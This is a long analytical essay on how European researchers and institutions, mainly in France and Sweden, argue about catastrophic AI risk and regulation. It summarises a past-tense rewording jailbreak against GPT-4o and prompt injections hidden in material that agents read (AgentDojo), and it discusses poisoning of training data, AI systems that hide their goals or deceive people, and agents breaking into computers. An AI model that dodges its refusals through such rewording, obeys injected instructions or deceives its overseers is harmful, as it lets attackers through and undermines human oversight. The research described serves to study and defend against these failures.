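In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), Ganascia criticises the idea of the technological singularity, a supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves so quickly that people lose all influence over what follows. Ganascia, who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He points out that this is a pattern in the history of an industry, not a law of nature, so it can't be extended indefinitely, and that miniaturisation must end at the size of atoms. He argues that more computing power would not amount to intelligence in any case. In his view, a learning program works with descriptions of the world and goals that people have supplied, and it has no autonomy in the philosophical sense of setting its own law.

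He then asks why the story is so popular. He compares it to gnostic religion, which also promises a break in time and an escape from the flesh. He compares the technology companies that warn of a distant catastrophe to firefighters who start fires. In his view, the warnings hide the companies' present political ambitions.

Ganascia's book is convincing against futurists who give a date for the singularity, but much less so against the loss-of-control argument, which does not depend on endless exponential growth or on machines that choose their own goals. Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher in Stuttgart, expects a slow handover of decisions, which would require no singularity. Moore's law has also mattered less than Ganascia assumed, because developers made large gains by buying more chips and finding better training methods.

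Julia called his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He regards AI as a box of specialised tools, made of mathematics and statistics, each better than people at one thing, as a hammer is better than a fist. A child recognises cats after seeing two or three, whereas a machine needs thousands of pictures. The computers that beat the world's best Go players used hundreds of kilowatts, while the human brain runs on about 20 watts and can do much else. He concludes that these tools cannot lead to a machine with a will of its own, so people decide what happens, and rules should govern how the tools are used.

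In 2025 Julia extended the argument to chatbots in a second book, *IA génératives, pas créatives*, and at a French Senate hearing that was widely watched online. The philosophy teacher Thibaut Giraud, who makes videos as Monsieur Phi, responded with a long list of what he considered factual errors. One was Julia's claim that ChatGPT is right about 64% of the time. The figure comes from a 2023 test in which Yejin Bang and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT a set of reasoning problems. It didn't measure how often ChatGPT's answers are true in general, and at two years old it was dated for a test of chatbots.

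Julia is right that a machine learns less efficiently than a child, but a system that learns inefficiently can still be dangerous. Whether programs deserve to be called intelligent also matters little, because the ones that find flaws in software would go on finding them even if they didn't. His comparison with a hammer was better when each system had one use than it is for general-purpose models that choose their own intermediate steps. His advice to regulate uses is also harder to follow when the developer doesn't know what the uses will be.

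### Chatila's case for binding rules

Chatila signed the pause letter but is not among the AI academics who signed the extinction statement. His reasons for wanting legal limits come from robotics, where a machine that misjudges its surroundings can hurt someone. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), which he wrote with six co-authors including Russell, Katharina Morik and Fosca Giannotti, describes machine-learning systems as opaque, prone to bias and capable of giving wrong answers. It also describes the alignment problem without mentioning superintelligence, stating that the objectives such systems optimise are not guaranteed to match the values that led people to choose them.

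This leads directly to an argument for regulation. If developers can't show from the inside why a system behaves as it does, somebody has to test it before a hospital or a court uses it, and a company in a hurry has little reason to do so voluntarily. Chatila had sat on the European Commission's expert group that wrote voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, which companies could ignore without penalty.

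It is difficult to decide what a test should certify. An aircraft inspector knows most of the ways a wing can fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, so a certificate may cover only the failures that examiners thought of. This objection is a reason to prefer continued monitoring and a duty to report incidents over a single examination before release. It is not a reason to leave the matter to the companies, and it applies more strongly to the most capable systems than to ordinary ones.

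### Recommendation algorithms as the first safety failure

Hoang and El-Mhamdi take alignment more seriously than LeCun does, but they think most people misjudge where the danger lies. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), they argued that the algorithms that choose what billions of people watch and read were already the most influential AI in the world, and already misaligned. A video platform gives its algorithm a simple goal, such as increasing the time people spend watching. The algorithm then promotes outrage and conspiracy theories because they hold people's attention, even though no one at the company wanted that result. Switching the algorithm off would be technically trivial, but the company earns its money from it.

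This is most of the loss-of-control argument, applied to a system far simpler than a human mind. The gravest case is Myanmar, where United Nations investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had helped people spread hatred against the Rohingya, whom the army killed and expelled in large numbers. Hoang and El-Mhamdi can call AI safety urgent without forecasting AGI if existing systems can contribute to atrocities. Hoang also co-founded Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare pairs of videos so that an algorithm can recommend what people judge worth watching instead of what keeps them watching.

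The algorithm's share of the harm is less certain. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Three months in a rich democracy is a mild test, and we can't infer much from it about Myanmar or about a whole society changing at once. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the link as established everywhere. There is also a difference in kind, because resistance to correction comes from a recommendation algorithm's owner rather than the algorithm itself, and courts and parliaments know how to deal with owners.

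El-Mhamdi, Hoang and colleagues made a more technical argument about language models in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), drawing on mathematical limits to learning from data that comes partly from liars. Honest people write differently from one another, so a filter can't safely throw out every text that looks odd. Propaganda that imitates a real minority looks just like that minority's writing, and a filter that removes one will remove the other. The more varied the honest data and the more details a model has to learn, the more damage a small share of poisoned texts can do. Since accurate models need huge amounts of varied text from the internet, El-Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that a model is unlikely ever to be both highly accurate and provably secure.

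The theorems rule out a guarantee of safety, but not a model that is safe enough in practice. Developers have since relied more on exercises with answers that a program can check, which strangers on the internet cannot easily poison. The argument still counts against LeCun's hope of designing safety into AI, because his world model would also have to learn from data that somebody else produced.

### The commission of 2023 and 2024

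The government set up its AI commission in September 2023 to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it. At least six of the 13 other members had ties to companies with a stake in AI: LeCun at Meta, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Julia at Renault, Bernard Charlès at the software company Dassault Systèmes, Arthur Mensch as head of Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral while it was lobbying over the AI Act. Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux came from Inria. The others included a law professor and a trade unionist. Neither Chatila nor any of the three AI academics in France who had signed the extinction statement was a member.

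The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the official English version of its report, describes the members as independent experts whom the government appointed in a personal capacity. They met weekly and reported 600 hearings with experts and interested parties. They gave the text their "general approval" as a majority consensus, so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to LeCun or Mensch.

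The commission discusses extinction in a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It says that people should not be afraid of AI but must be vigilant, and that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". Hardly anyone had claimed that it would. The signatories of the extinction statement wanted governments to reduce a risk in advance, and an assurance about the models of March 2024 doesn't answer that concern.

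Critics accused the commission of mocking the warnings and of confusing the extinction statement with the pause letter. The second charge is correct. The commission writes that in the spring of 2023 a group of experts and celebrities called for making the prevention of human extinction a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear conflict. This describes the extinction statement, but the footnote gives the title, publisher and date of the pause letter.

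The same sentence contains two further mistakes. The commission puts the number of signatories at 60, which is far too low for either text. It also says the signatories warned of "out-of-control AI", but the extinction statement names no cause and also covers misuse. These errors don't change the commission's recommendations. But the statement is only one sentence long, and the commission's 15 rapporteurs could have checked it. The errors suggest that few people involved had read it with any interest.

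The charge of mockery against the commission is only partly fair. The commission writes, "The extinction of mankind is no mean feat!" and recalls the old fear that the speed of trains would blind their passengers. The same page has a drawing from 1900 against electricity. In its summary, the commission also dismisses "horror scenarios put forward by some". A reader who had signed the extinction statement would reasonably feel ridiculed.

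In its comparison with trains, the commission also says that some of the old fears were justified and that railway accidents required a response from the authorities. It says that no AI yet surpasses people in all tasks, "let alone" threatens humanity's existence, and that such prospects are hypothetical, may never materialise and cannot determine the whole approach to AI. But it says they "call for vigilance", and that France therefore needs to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks. France set up an evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025. The commission also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and determine how to audit AI systems, which is much the same as what some signatories of the pause letter had asked for.

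The commission's claims about misuse have held up less well. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an internet search did, citing an experiment by the American research organisation RAND. That was a defensible summary of the evidence at the time, but the precautions AI developers took in 2025 suggest that it no longer is. The commission also saw no sign that AI would permanently shift the balance between criminal hackers and defenders, provided the defenders used it too, but this question is still open.

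In a later chapter, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission said that people should prepare for AI that is smarter than they are. It expected models to learn to reason and do mathematics, probably through a mixture of machine learning and logical methods, and expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas. This was a bold forecast for a group that included LeCun and Julia, and a good one. But the commission gave no reason for thinking the change would "in all likelihood" be gradual. The bad future it described consisted of weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated power, and did not include loss of control. A chart of risks elsewhere in the report lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident", but the commission didn't explain either in the text.

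It is unclear whether the members' interests shaped the report. The commission recommended a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for companies that train models, and support for open models, which it thought could improve security as well as competition. Mistral stood to gain from all three and Meta from the last. But economists with no shares in either company could have reached the same conclusions, and the government had asked for a plan to catch up, which made long chapters on extinction unlikely whoever the members were. The commission's membership is a better explanation for what the report leaves out, because nobody known for taking the loss-of-control argument seriously was at the weekly meetings to object to the joke or correct the footnote.

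### CeSIA and the French public

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is the main organisation in France that makes the argument the commission left out. It grew out of training camps on machine-learning safety. It now gives courses at the École normale supérieure in Paris and in a master's programme in applied mathematics, and calls them the first accredited AI safety courses in the country. CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* describes the organisation as an independent centre of expertise and a think tank on major AI risks.

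Segerie, CeSIA's director, argues that control methods are falling behind what the systems can do, citing the spread of biotechnology that can be used for both medicine and attacks, and the appearance of AI agents that deceive. The abstract of his talk in ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* describes CeSIA as an official evaluator for the EU's AI Act and the leader of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. These roles conflict slightly, since an evaluator should be ready to find that a model is safe, while a campaign needs evidence that models are dangerous. The OECD's profile *Charbel-Raphael Segerie* rightly lists him under civil society, and his statements are evidence of what an informed advocate thinks. The courses may matter more in the long run, because they reach students who will later hold research posts.

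In spring 2026 CeSIA published a poll it had commissioned from OpinionWay. According to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, only 8% of French people wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. 75% feared losing control of certain AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Respondents favoured putting safety, rights and ethics before performance and innovation in AI by 62% to 21%.

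CeSIA's announcement doesn't give the sample size, fieldwork dates or full questions, and the sponsor has an interest in the result. The poll also measured support for international red lines, which CeSIA campaigns for, by asking about agreements to ban uses of AI that threaten human life. Eight in ten were in favour, which is surprisingly low for a question worded that way. The 8% figure is striking, but half the respondents chose neither to speed up nor to slow down or pause.

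Polls with other sponsors help to separate the finding from the framing.

| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Result for France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, May and June 2023 | AXA, an insurer | 19,000 people in 15 countries | 68% wanted a pause in AI development |
| OpinionWay, published spring 2026 | CeSIA | not stated in the announcement | 42% wanted a sharp slowdown or a pause |
| Elabe, June 2026 | Hauts-de-France region | 1,503 adults | 46% wanted strong rules even if innovation slowed |
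| Public First, published September 2026 | Politico | six Western countries | 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |

The Elabe poll, which Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) summarises, shows how much poll results depend on the answers offered. When people could also choose rules balanced with innovation, 43% did so, almost as many as the 46% who wanted strong rules regardless of the consequences. The French may be worried about AI, but 65% of respondents in the same survey used AI tools.

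CeSIA's result on public fear holds up. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports the Public First poll, in which a majority of the French saw a real risk of humanity's destruction and Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see one. Politico had no campaign to promote, although the poll appeared after a summer of alarming news. Somebody who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% might well call that a moderate risk, so the 62.3% does not necessarily show that the public is far more frightened than AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%.

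The contrast with the political elite is clearer. Just before its passage about trains, the AI commission cited the 68% who wanted a pause. It interpreted the figure as a sign of the fear that accompanies every new technology, and recommended spending €5 billion a year to speed up AI development.

### From the Paris summit to the break-ins

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. The first of these summits, in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. In Paris, Macron announced that "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate", and most of the news was about investment. CeSIA later complained that the summit had brought no significant progress on international coordination over risks, and that the government was doing the opposite of what citizens wanted. The first complaint is easier to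 support than the second, because few voters choose a president for his position on AI. The summit's enthusiasm for open models and European companies was close to what LeCun had been recommending.

CeSIA's hopes rose again in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The model had found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during a collaboration with Mozilla. CeSIA noted that even the American government was now considering whether to approve models before release, and urged France to use its presidency of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, to seek an agreement on AI safety. This was politically shrewd, because the French objection to strict rules had always been that the Americans would race ahead without such rules.

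The break-ins of that summer tested the sceptics' arguments more directly. Agents built on language models broke into other organisations' computers, although they had no body, no childhood of visual experience and, as far as anyone knows, no wish to dominate. They also lacked autonomy in Ganascia's sense, because people had given them the task. LeCun can fairly answer that this is a long way from extinction, and that a system with proper guardrails would have rejected the plan. But the companies had deployed these agents and did not have a system with such guardrails to deploy.

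## Researchers elsewhere on the continent

In Sweden, two professors have argued opposite sides of the question for years. Olle Häggström, a Chalmers mathematician who signed both open letters of 2023, thinks AI could kill everyone and wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thinks such warnings distract from present systems and the people responsible for them. The two debated on a panel in October 2023.

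### Häggström's case

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) makes a two-part argument, beginning with capability. Häggström argues that machines can, in principle, far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, because evolution produced human intelligence through small, blind improvements and it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible mind. He also thinks this could happen soon. A well-known forecast from 2020 put the breakthrough around the middle of the century, but by 2024 many people at the leading companies expected it within ten years.

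For the second part, on motivation, Häggström relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Together with the power-seeking argument, this means that a system with the wrong goal might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. It wouldn't need a robot body, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

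The point about evolution is convincing, but it doesn't establish when such systems will arrive, and the short forecasts come largely from people who work at AI companies or used to. The orthogonality thesis shows that an intelligent system could have terrible goals, but not that a trained one will. Häggström adds that only a minuscule fraction of all possible goals put human welfare first. This isn't decisive, because developers train models on human writing and human feedback rather than picking goals at random. Häggström answers this objection in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) by distinguishing knowing human values from endorsing them. A model can learn everything about our morals from our books and still not act on them. He also points out that people, the most intelligent species so far, keep pigs and chickens in factory farms.

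### Dignum's case

Dignum answered the pause letter twice in 2023. In *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023), she and five colleagues in Sweden argued for governance and for research that brings in the humanities and social sciences, "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks". She also coordinated the writing of *From fear to action* (Baum, Bryson and colleagues, 2023), a longer reply by 13 authors from several countries, which appeared on 18 May.

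According to Baum, Bryson and colleagues, the biggest risk is that fairly weak AI systems do economic and social damage because people develop or use them irresponsibly. Their examples include discrimination, mass manipulation and the concentration of wealth and power. A halt to training larger models would leave the existing ones in use. They want society to treat AI as a product, with safety rules and liability. They think a "mystical" view of AI makes people feel that its course is inevitable and weakens their will to govern it. They accept rational debate about AGI as long as it rests on facts.

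The point about existing models is right, and the pause letter contained little about them. *From fear to action* is less convincing when it claims that many current initiatives went far beyond what the letter asked for. Its examples were mostly voluntary principles, standards and laws still under negotiation, and none could have stopped a company from training a more powerful model that spring. Product liability also works best for harm that a court can compensate afterwards.

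One of the 13 authors was Holger Hoos of Aachen. The article says that focusing on imagined futures with a "catastrophic loss of control" detracts from serious present problems. Twelve days after it was published, Hoos was listed as a signatory of the extinction statement. He may have seen no conflict, since someone can want most of the attention to go to present harms and some to extinction. But his signature shows how poorly a jointly written text can represent the views of any one author.

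### Do the warnings distract?

Häggström examines the charge of distraction more carefully than most people who make it. If attention to the dangers of AI is fixed, every article about extinction replaces one about discrimination. But warnings about extinction may also increase interest in the whole subject. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, ten of them about extinction. If the number about extinction rises to 40 and the total stays at 100, articles about present harms fall from 90 to 60. If the total rises to 150, they increase from 90 to 110.

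Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters and found that they had risen substantially during 2023. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethical problems. Grunewald's result is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT would have drawn attention to AI ethics in any case, and an experiment on readers doesn't measure how ministries divide their budgets. Häggström himself calls the evidence inconclusive. Still, the existing evidence is against the distraction argument, and Dignum's two replies of 2023 contain none in its favour.

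Another weakness of the argument is that whether extinction deserves attention depends mostly on how likely it is, and Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the likelihood is negligible. He cites his debate with Dignum as a typical example of weak counterarguments, though he is judging his own opponent. He then offers psychological explanations for why ethicists dismiss the risk, such as a habit of opening talks with jokes about the Terminator films, or a political outlook that has trouble with a danger that threatens everybody equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. It is also the least useful, because anyone could speculate in the same way about why a mathematician like him is drawn to an abstract argument about extinction.

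Dignum has since explained further why she rejects the idea that machines will overtake us. In *The AI Paradox*, published in February 2026, she criticises both the claim that AI will solve almost everything and the claim that it is an uncontrollable threat. "We decide it. Together," she said of AI's future in Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026). That July she told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that AI is not like the weather, because people build it and can choose not to. She described AGI as an "artificial god" that companies are selling as the answer to all problems. She also argued that if AGI means something more intelligent than any single person, it already exists, because people who work together well are more intelligent than any one of them.

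Her point about cooperation is a good reply to the claim that a single highly intelligent machine would automatically beat humanity. But copies of an AI system can cooperate too, and Häggström's scenario involves hundreds of thousands of digital researchers working at once. He agrees with her point about choice. When a Swedish newspaper editor told him "the die is cast", he answered that nobody has built superintelligence yet, so it is still possible not to. Both also distrust the companies.

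Dignum and Häggström seem to disagree mainly about whether an AI system can become dangerous in its own right. Dignum holds that the danger lies in human choices about what to build, where to use it and who controls it. Häggström agrees that the choice to build is human, but thinks that after a certain point people may not get another choice. In the subtitle of a July 2026 post listed in *Crunch Time for Humanity*, he suggested that the deepest divide in the debate is between two views of what makes AI dangerous, not between optimists and critics. If he is right about the point of no return, Dignum's instruments of liability and democratic oversight have to work before it, which she could accept without agreeing that the point is near.

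Häggström and Dignum also rank the problem differently. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a lecture given in Lund in May 2025, Häggström (2025) called the handling of AI the greatest and most urgent question for humanity, ahead even of climate change. Dignum told the Carnegie Council that people in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria have more central problems. That is true today, but it doesn't settle what governments in rich countries should do about a risk that would also affect Nigeria.

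Häggström doesn't think the probability of catastrophe has to be high for the risk to be unacceptable. In August 2025 he compared the situation to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car (Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Nobody would agree to that. The comparison captures the lack of consent, because AI companies haven't asked the people they put at risk, but it understates the benefit. A technology that might cure serious diseases is worth more than five minutes, and some very ill people might accept the risk.

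### Other voices in Sweden

Häggström's critics include a colleague at his university, Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. In spring 2023 she co-wrote a newspaper article accusing him of scaremongering. She told the University of Gothenburg's *GU Journal* that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence, that a larger neural network would not necessarily become superintelligent, and that there was no scientific evidence that language models want to replace humans. She was more worried about fake information, fraud, political influence campaigns and energy use.

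Johansson was right to correct people who thought ChatGPT was conscious, but neither the misuse argument nor the loss-of-control argument requires AI to be conscious. Her caution about scaling was reasonable for the models of 2023. Häggström told the same magazine that AGI would most likely arrive within a decade "or even next year", though it might take 20 or 30 years. That range is so wide that his forecast is hard to prove wrong. Both wanted legislation, but Johansson wanted companies to take responsibility for their products and training data, while Häggström wanted an international ban as strict as the rules on nuclear weapons.

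Sara Mazur, who chairs WASP, Sweden's large AI research programme, took the pause letter as a reason for more research. In IVA's *Open AI research the only way forward* (2023), she doubted that a pause was possible and said that good rules require knowledge, which comes from open research. This is a fair point, though one would expect it from the head of a research programme. Among other things, she defended a Nordic language model that the letter would not have affected, because it only concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4.

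### Switzerland: ants and jailbreaks

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, believes in superintelligence more firmly than most people who fear it, though he is often grouped with the sceptics. As a teenager he decided to build an AI scientist far cleverer than himself. In a 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he rated the chance of badly made AI wiping us out as "Low for the next few months". He rated the chance that an AI could improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days as high over the next few decades.

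He is calm because he expects such machines to lose interest in us. In 2017 he told the consulting firm BCG that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another. He added that people are cleverer than ants but have not set out to kill them all.

Schmidhuber's comparison with ants is not very comforting. People don't hate ants, but they pour concrete over anthills when they want a car park. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny and live almost everywhere, while larger animals that need land we want have done much worse. His prediction would reassure us only if the machines needed nothing that we need, such as energy, land or water.

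In May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and others were warning about AI, Schmidhuber said that what was coming was inevitable and that people should learn to embrace it (Taylor 2023, *Optimistic Rise Of Artificial Intelligence Is Not To Be Feared*). Häggström and Dignum would object to the word "inevitable". A year later Schmidhuber told a Chinese magazine that children born after 2020 would grow up in an "awesome" world. He said that larger language models have little to do with AGI, which will have to learn as babies do, by inventing its own experiments. He also expected everybody to profit from AI, because computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years (Tian 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*). Cheap AI is a good answer to the fear that a few companies will own it all, but it makes misuse harder to prevent, since attackers benefit from the same prices. Schmidhuber now works at a Saudi university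 as well as in Switzerland.

The technical work at Switzerland's two federal universities is probably more useful than his forecasts. At EPFL in Lausanne, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tested in 2024 whether models that refuse dangerous requests would also refuse them in the past tense. They asked, for example, how people used to make a Molotov cocktail rather than how to make one. With 20 attempts per request, this rewording raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o answered from 1% to 88%. That year, Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases, and in 8% when a second program screened for them.

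Researchers can run these experiments without having any opinion about extinction. The results still support one step of the misuse argument, because they show how easily a person can get past a safeguard by rephrasing a question. The earlier count of signatories to the extinction statement included no AI academics from Switzerland, so it doesn't reflect this work.

### Prague: losing control without a takeover

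Jan Kulveit leads a group at Charles University in Prague that studies alignment in systems made up of many people and AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he and five co-authors argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI plots against them.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions can neglect people without suffering for it. A government that earns its revenue from automated industry has less to fear from a strike. People's loss of influence in one area would also spread to others, since companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence politics, and governments could use AI to influence culture. Each step might look sensible to those who took it, because whoever refused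 to automate would fall behind.

This argument goes further than the gradual handover of decisions that Thilo Hagendorff described in Germany, because here people lose their bargaining power as well as their oversight. It is also close to Dignum's concerns about power and democratic control. Its weak point is the assumption that institutions will neglect people once they no longer need them. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Several have rulers who care little for their citizens' opinions, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people if they exist before the money arrives. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that Norway still needs its nurses and police officers, and that there has never been a state that needed almost none of its people.

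### Belgium and the Netherlands

The debate in Belgium began in March 2023, when newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. On 31 March, nine days after the pause letter, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven and four co-authors, including the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, published an open letter titled *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. They argued that people can form emotional bonds with a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is software, so labelling it as a machine doesn't protect them enough.

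The letter concerned a present harm and made no forecast about superintelligence. One case can't show how often chatbots do this, or what would have happened to the man without one. But the ability the letter warned about also matters to the loss-of-control argument, because Häggström's system has no body and would have to act through people it had manipulated. Research on manipulation done for Smuha's reasons could therefore produce results that Häggström needs.

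Three academics at Radboud University in Nijmegen dismissed the risk more firmly in an undated opinion article for Radboud Recharge, the university's magazine. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Marvin van Bekkum work on law, and Djoerd Hiemstra on data science. They wrote that there is "no real risk" of AI wiping out humanity, and that the idea distracts from lost privacy, discrimination, electricity use and the power of large technology companies. They gave good evidence of discrimination, noting that American police had repeatedly arrested the wrong person because facial recognition works badly for darker skin.

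Their case against extinction is much weaker. They say that AI systems cannot learn new things, that general AI will take a very long time if it ever comes, and that language models could not become conscious. The first claim was already too broad, because some models could learn a task from a few examples, and the third is irrelevant to extinction. Expertise in data protection law is a good reason to listen to them on privacy, but not on how quickly machine learning will advance.

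In September 2023, Leiden University's *Live Q&A with OpenAI* (2023) invited students and the public to The Hague to discuss existential risk with three OpenAI researchers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later left the company and became prominent for forecasting that advanced AI would arrive soon. Philosophers on the continent have since begun to examine the sceptics' arguments more systematically. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), which Utrecht University lists among its research, reconstructs three of them, including the distraction argument and the argument that people will have several chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Such work was overdue because sceptics had mostly made their case in newspapers, where they did not have to state every premise.

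### Italy and Spain

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi is the best-known European critic of superintelligence fears, though he fits this group only loosely. He was at Oxford when he wrote *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), and has since held chairs at both Bologna and Yale. He called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible". He thinks machines succeed without understanding anything, because people rearrange the world to suit them, as a dishwasher works because we load it. After ChatGPT appeared, he described language models as agents without intelligence.

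That description is less reassuring than Floridi's earlier view. An agent that acts effectively without understanding what it does can still break into a computer, and may be harder to reason with. His point about dishwashers is also weaker now, because language models work with documents and websites that people made for other people. His argument that responsibility stays with humans is stronger.

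Ramón López de Mántaras, a founder of AI research in Spain, reached a similar conclusion from within computer science. In *The Future of AI* (2018) he argued that machines lack common sense because they have no body with which to explore the world, and that the real dangers were already here, in surveillance, autonomous weapons and the power of internet companies. He considered the singularity highly improbable, but he also thought that a general AI, if it came, would be alien to us and have different values and needs, and that this was a reason to consider ethical limits on its development. This is close to Häggström's worry about motivation.

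### Country, discipline or research topic

| Researcher | Country | Field | View | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olle Häggström | Sweden | Mathematics, AI safety | AI may soon escape control and kill everyone | 2023–2026 |
| Virginia Dignum | Sweden | Responsible AI | The danger lies in human choices | 2023–2026 |
| Moa Johansson | Sweden | Data science and AI | No imminent extinction risk from language models | 2023 |
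| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Switzerland | Neural networks | Superintelligence will come and mostly ignore us | 2011–2024 |
| Jan Kulveit | Czech Republic | Alignment | People may lose control gradually | 2025 |
| Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and Hiemstra | Netherlands | Law, data science | No real risk of extinction | undated |
| Ramón López de Mántaras | Spain | AI | The singularity is highly improbable | 2018 |

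A researcher's country explains little about their views on catastrophic AI risk. The three researchers in Sweden disagree with one another, even though two of them work at the same university. Marcus Liwicki, in Luleå, held a fourth position, doubting AGI mainly because of its cost. Researchers in Germany and France disagreed just as widely.

Discipline explains researchers' views only slightly better. Johansson, Schmidhuber, Hiemstra and López de Mántaras all come from computer science, but Schmidhuber expects superintelligence and the others doubted that it was near. Dignum studied applied mathematics before AI, so training in mathematics doesn't reliably lead to Häggström's conclusions. Lawyers and ethicists tend to put present harms first, but Johansson does too, as a computer scientist.

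These researchers' views differ most clearly by research topic. The two in the table who work on AI safety or alignment are also the two who fear a loss of control, while those who study the effects of existing systems worry about those systems. The professional safety researchers in Field's survey fit the same pattern. There are exceptions, such as Hoos, who works on automated reasoning but wants to ban research aimed at AGI.

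It is also partly circular, because people choose topics they consider important. Häggström was an established mathematician before he turned to AI risk, so his concern more likely led to his safety work than resulted from it. Working among others who share a concern may then strengthen it, and the same goes for people who study discrimination.

Clear disagreements between researchers in the same country show that nationality doesn't decide what a researcher thinks, but the nine people here are far too few to show how common each view is. Most were included because they are known for an opinion, which favours people with strong ones. Kulveit is the only Czech researcher here, included because he leads an alignment group in the country, and a different Czech researcher could have held the opposite view. Including Nuria Oliver in Spain and Matthias Samwald in Austria, who helped draft the EU's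 code of practice, might have made their countries look more concerned. Someone would have to ask doctoral students for their opinions before they choose a subject, and again some years later, to find out whether researchers' opinions come from their topics or influence which topics they choose.

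## What research networks ask for and what funders pay for

Less than four weeks after the extinction statement appeared with Holger Hoos's name on it, he and Morten Irgens published *AI made in Europe* (2023), a position paper for the research network CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE. The paper does not mention extinction, but Hoos had probably not changed his mind. Researchers write such papers to persuade governments and the European Commission to spend money, so their contents depend on what funders might pay for as well as what the writers believe.

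### A CERN for AI

Hoos and Irgens argue that Europe relies on AI from a few foreign companies, and that technological dependence leads to economic and political dependence. They want a "CERN for AI", a large public centre with the computing power that European universities and companies lack. They discuss safety briefly, observing that people already use generative AI widely although its weaknesses are poorly understood, and that it fails the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI.

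They compare the situation with the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome for profit and governments paid for a public effort so that everyone could use the results. CLAIRE also wants advanced AI to be available "broadly and publicly". The comparison is a good argument against a private monopoly but a poor guide to safety, because a published model, unlike a published genome, follows instructions from anybody, including the attackers in the misuse argument.

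In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023), CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. This is roughly €16.7 billion a year, or twelve times CERN's annual budget. They wanted Europeans to have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by 2030. They defined "trustworthy" by the EU's seven criteria: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

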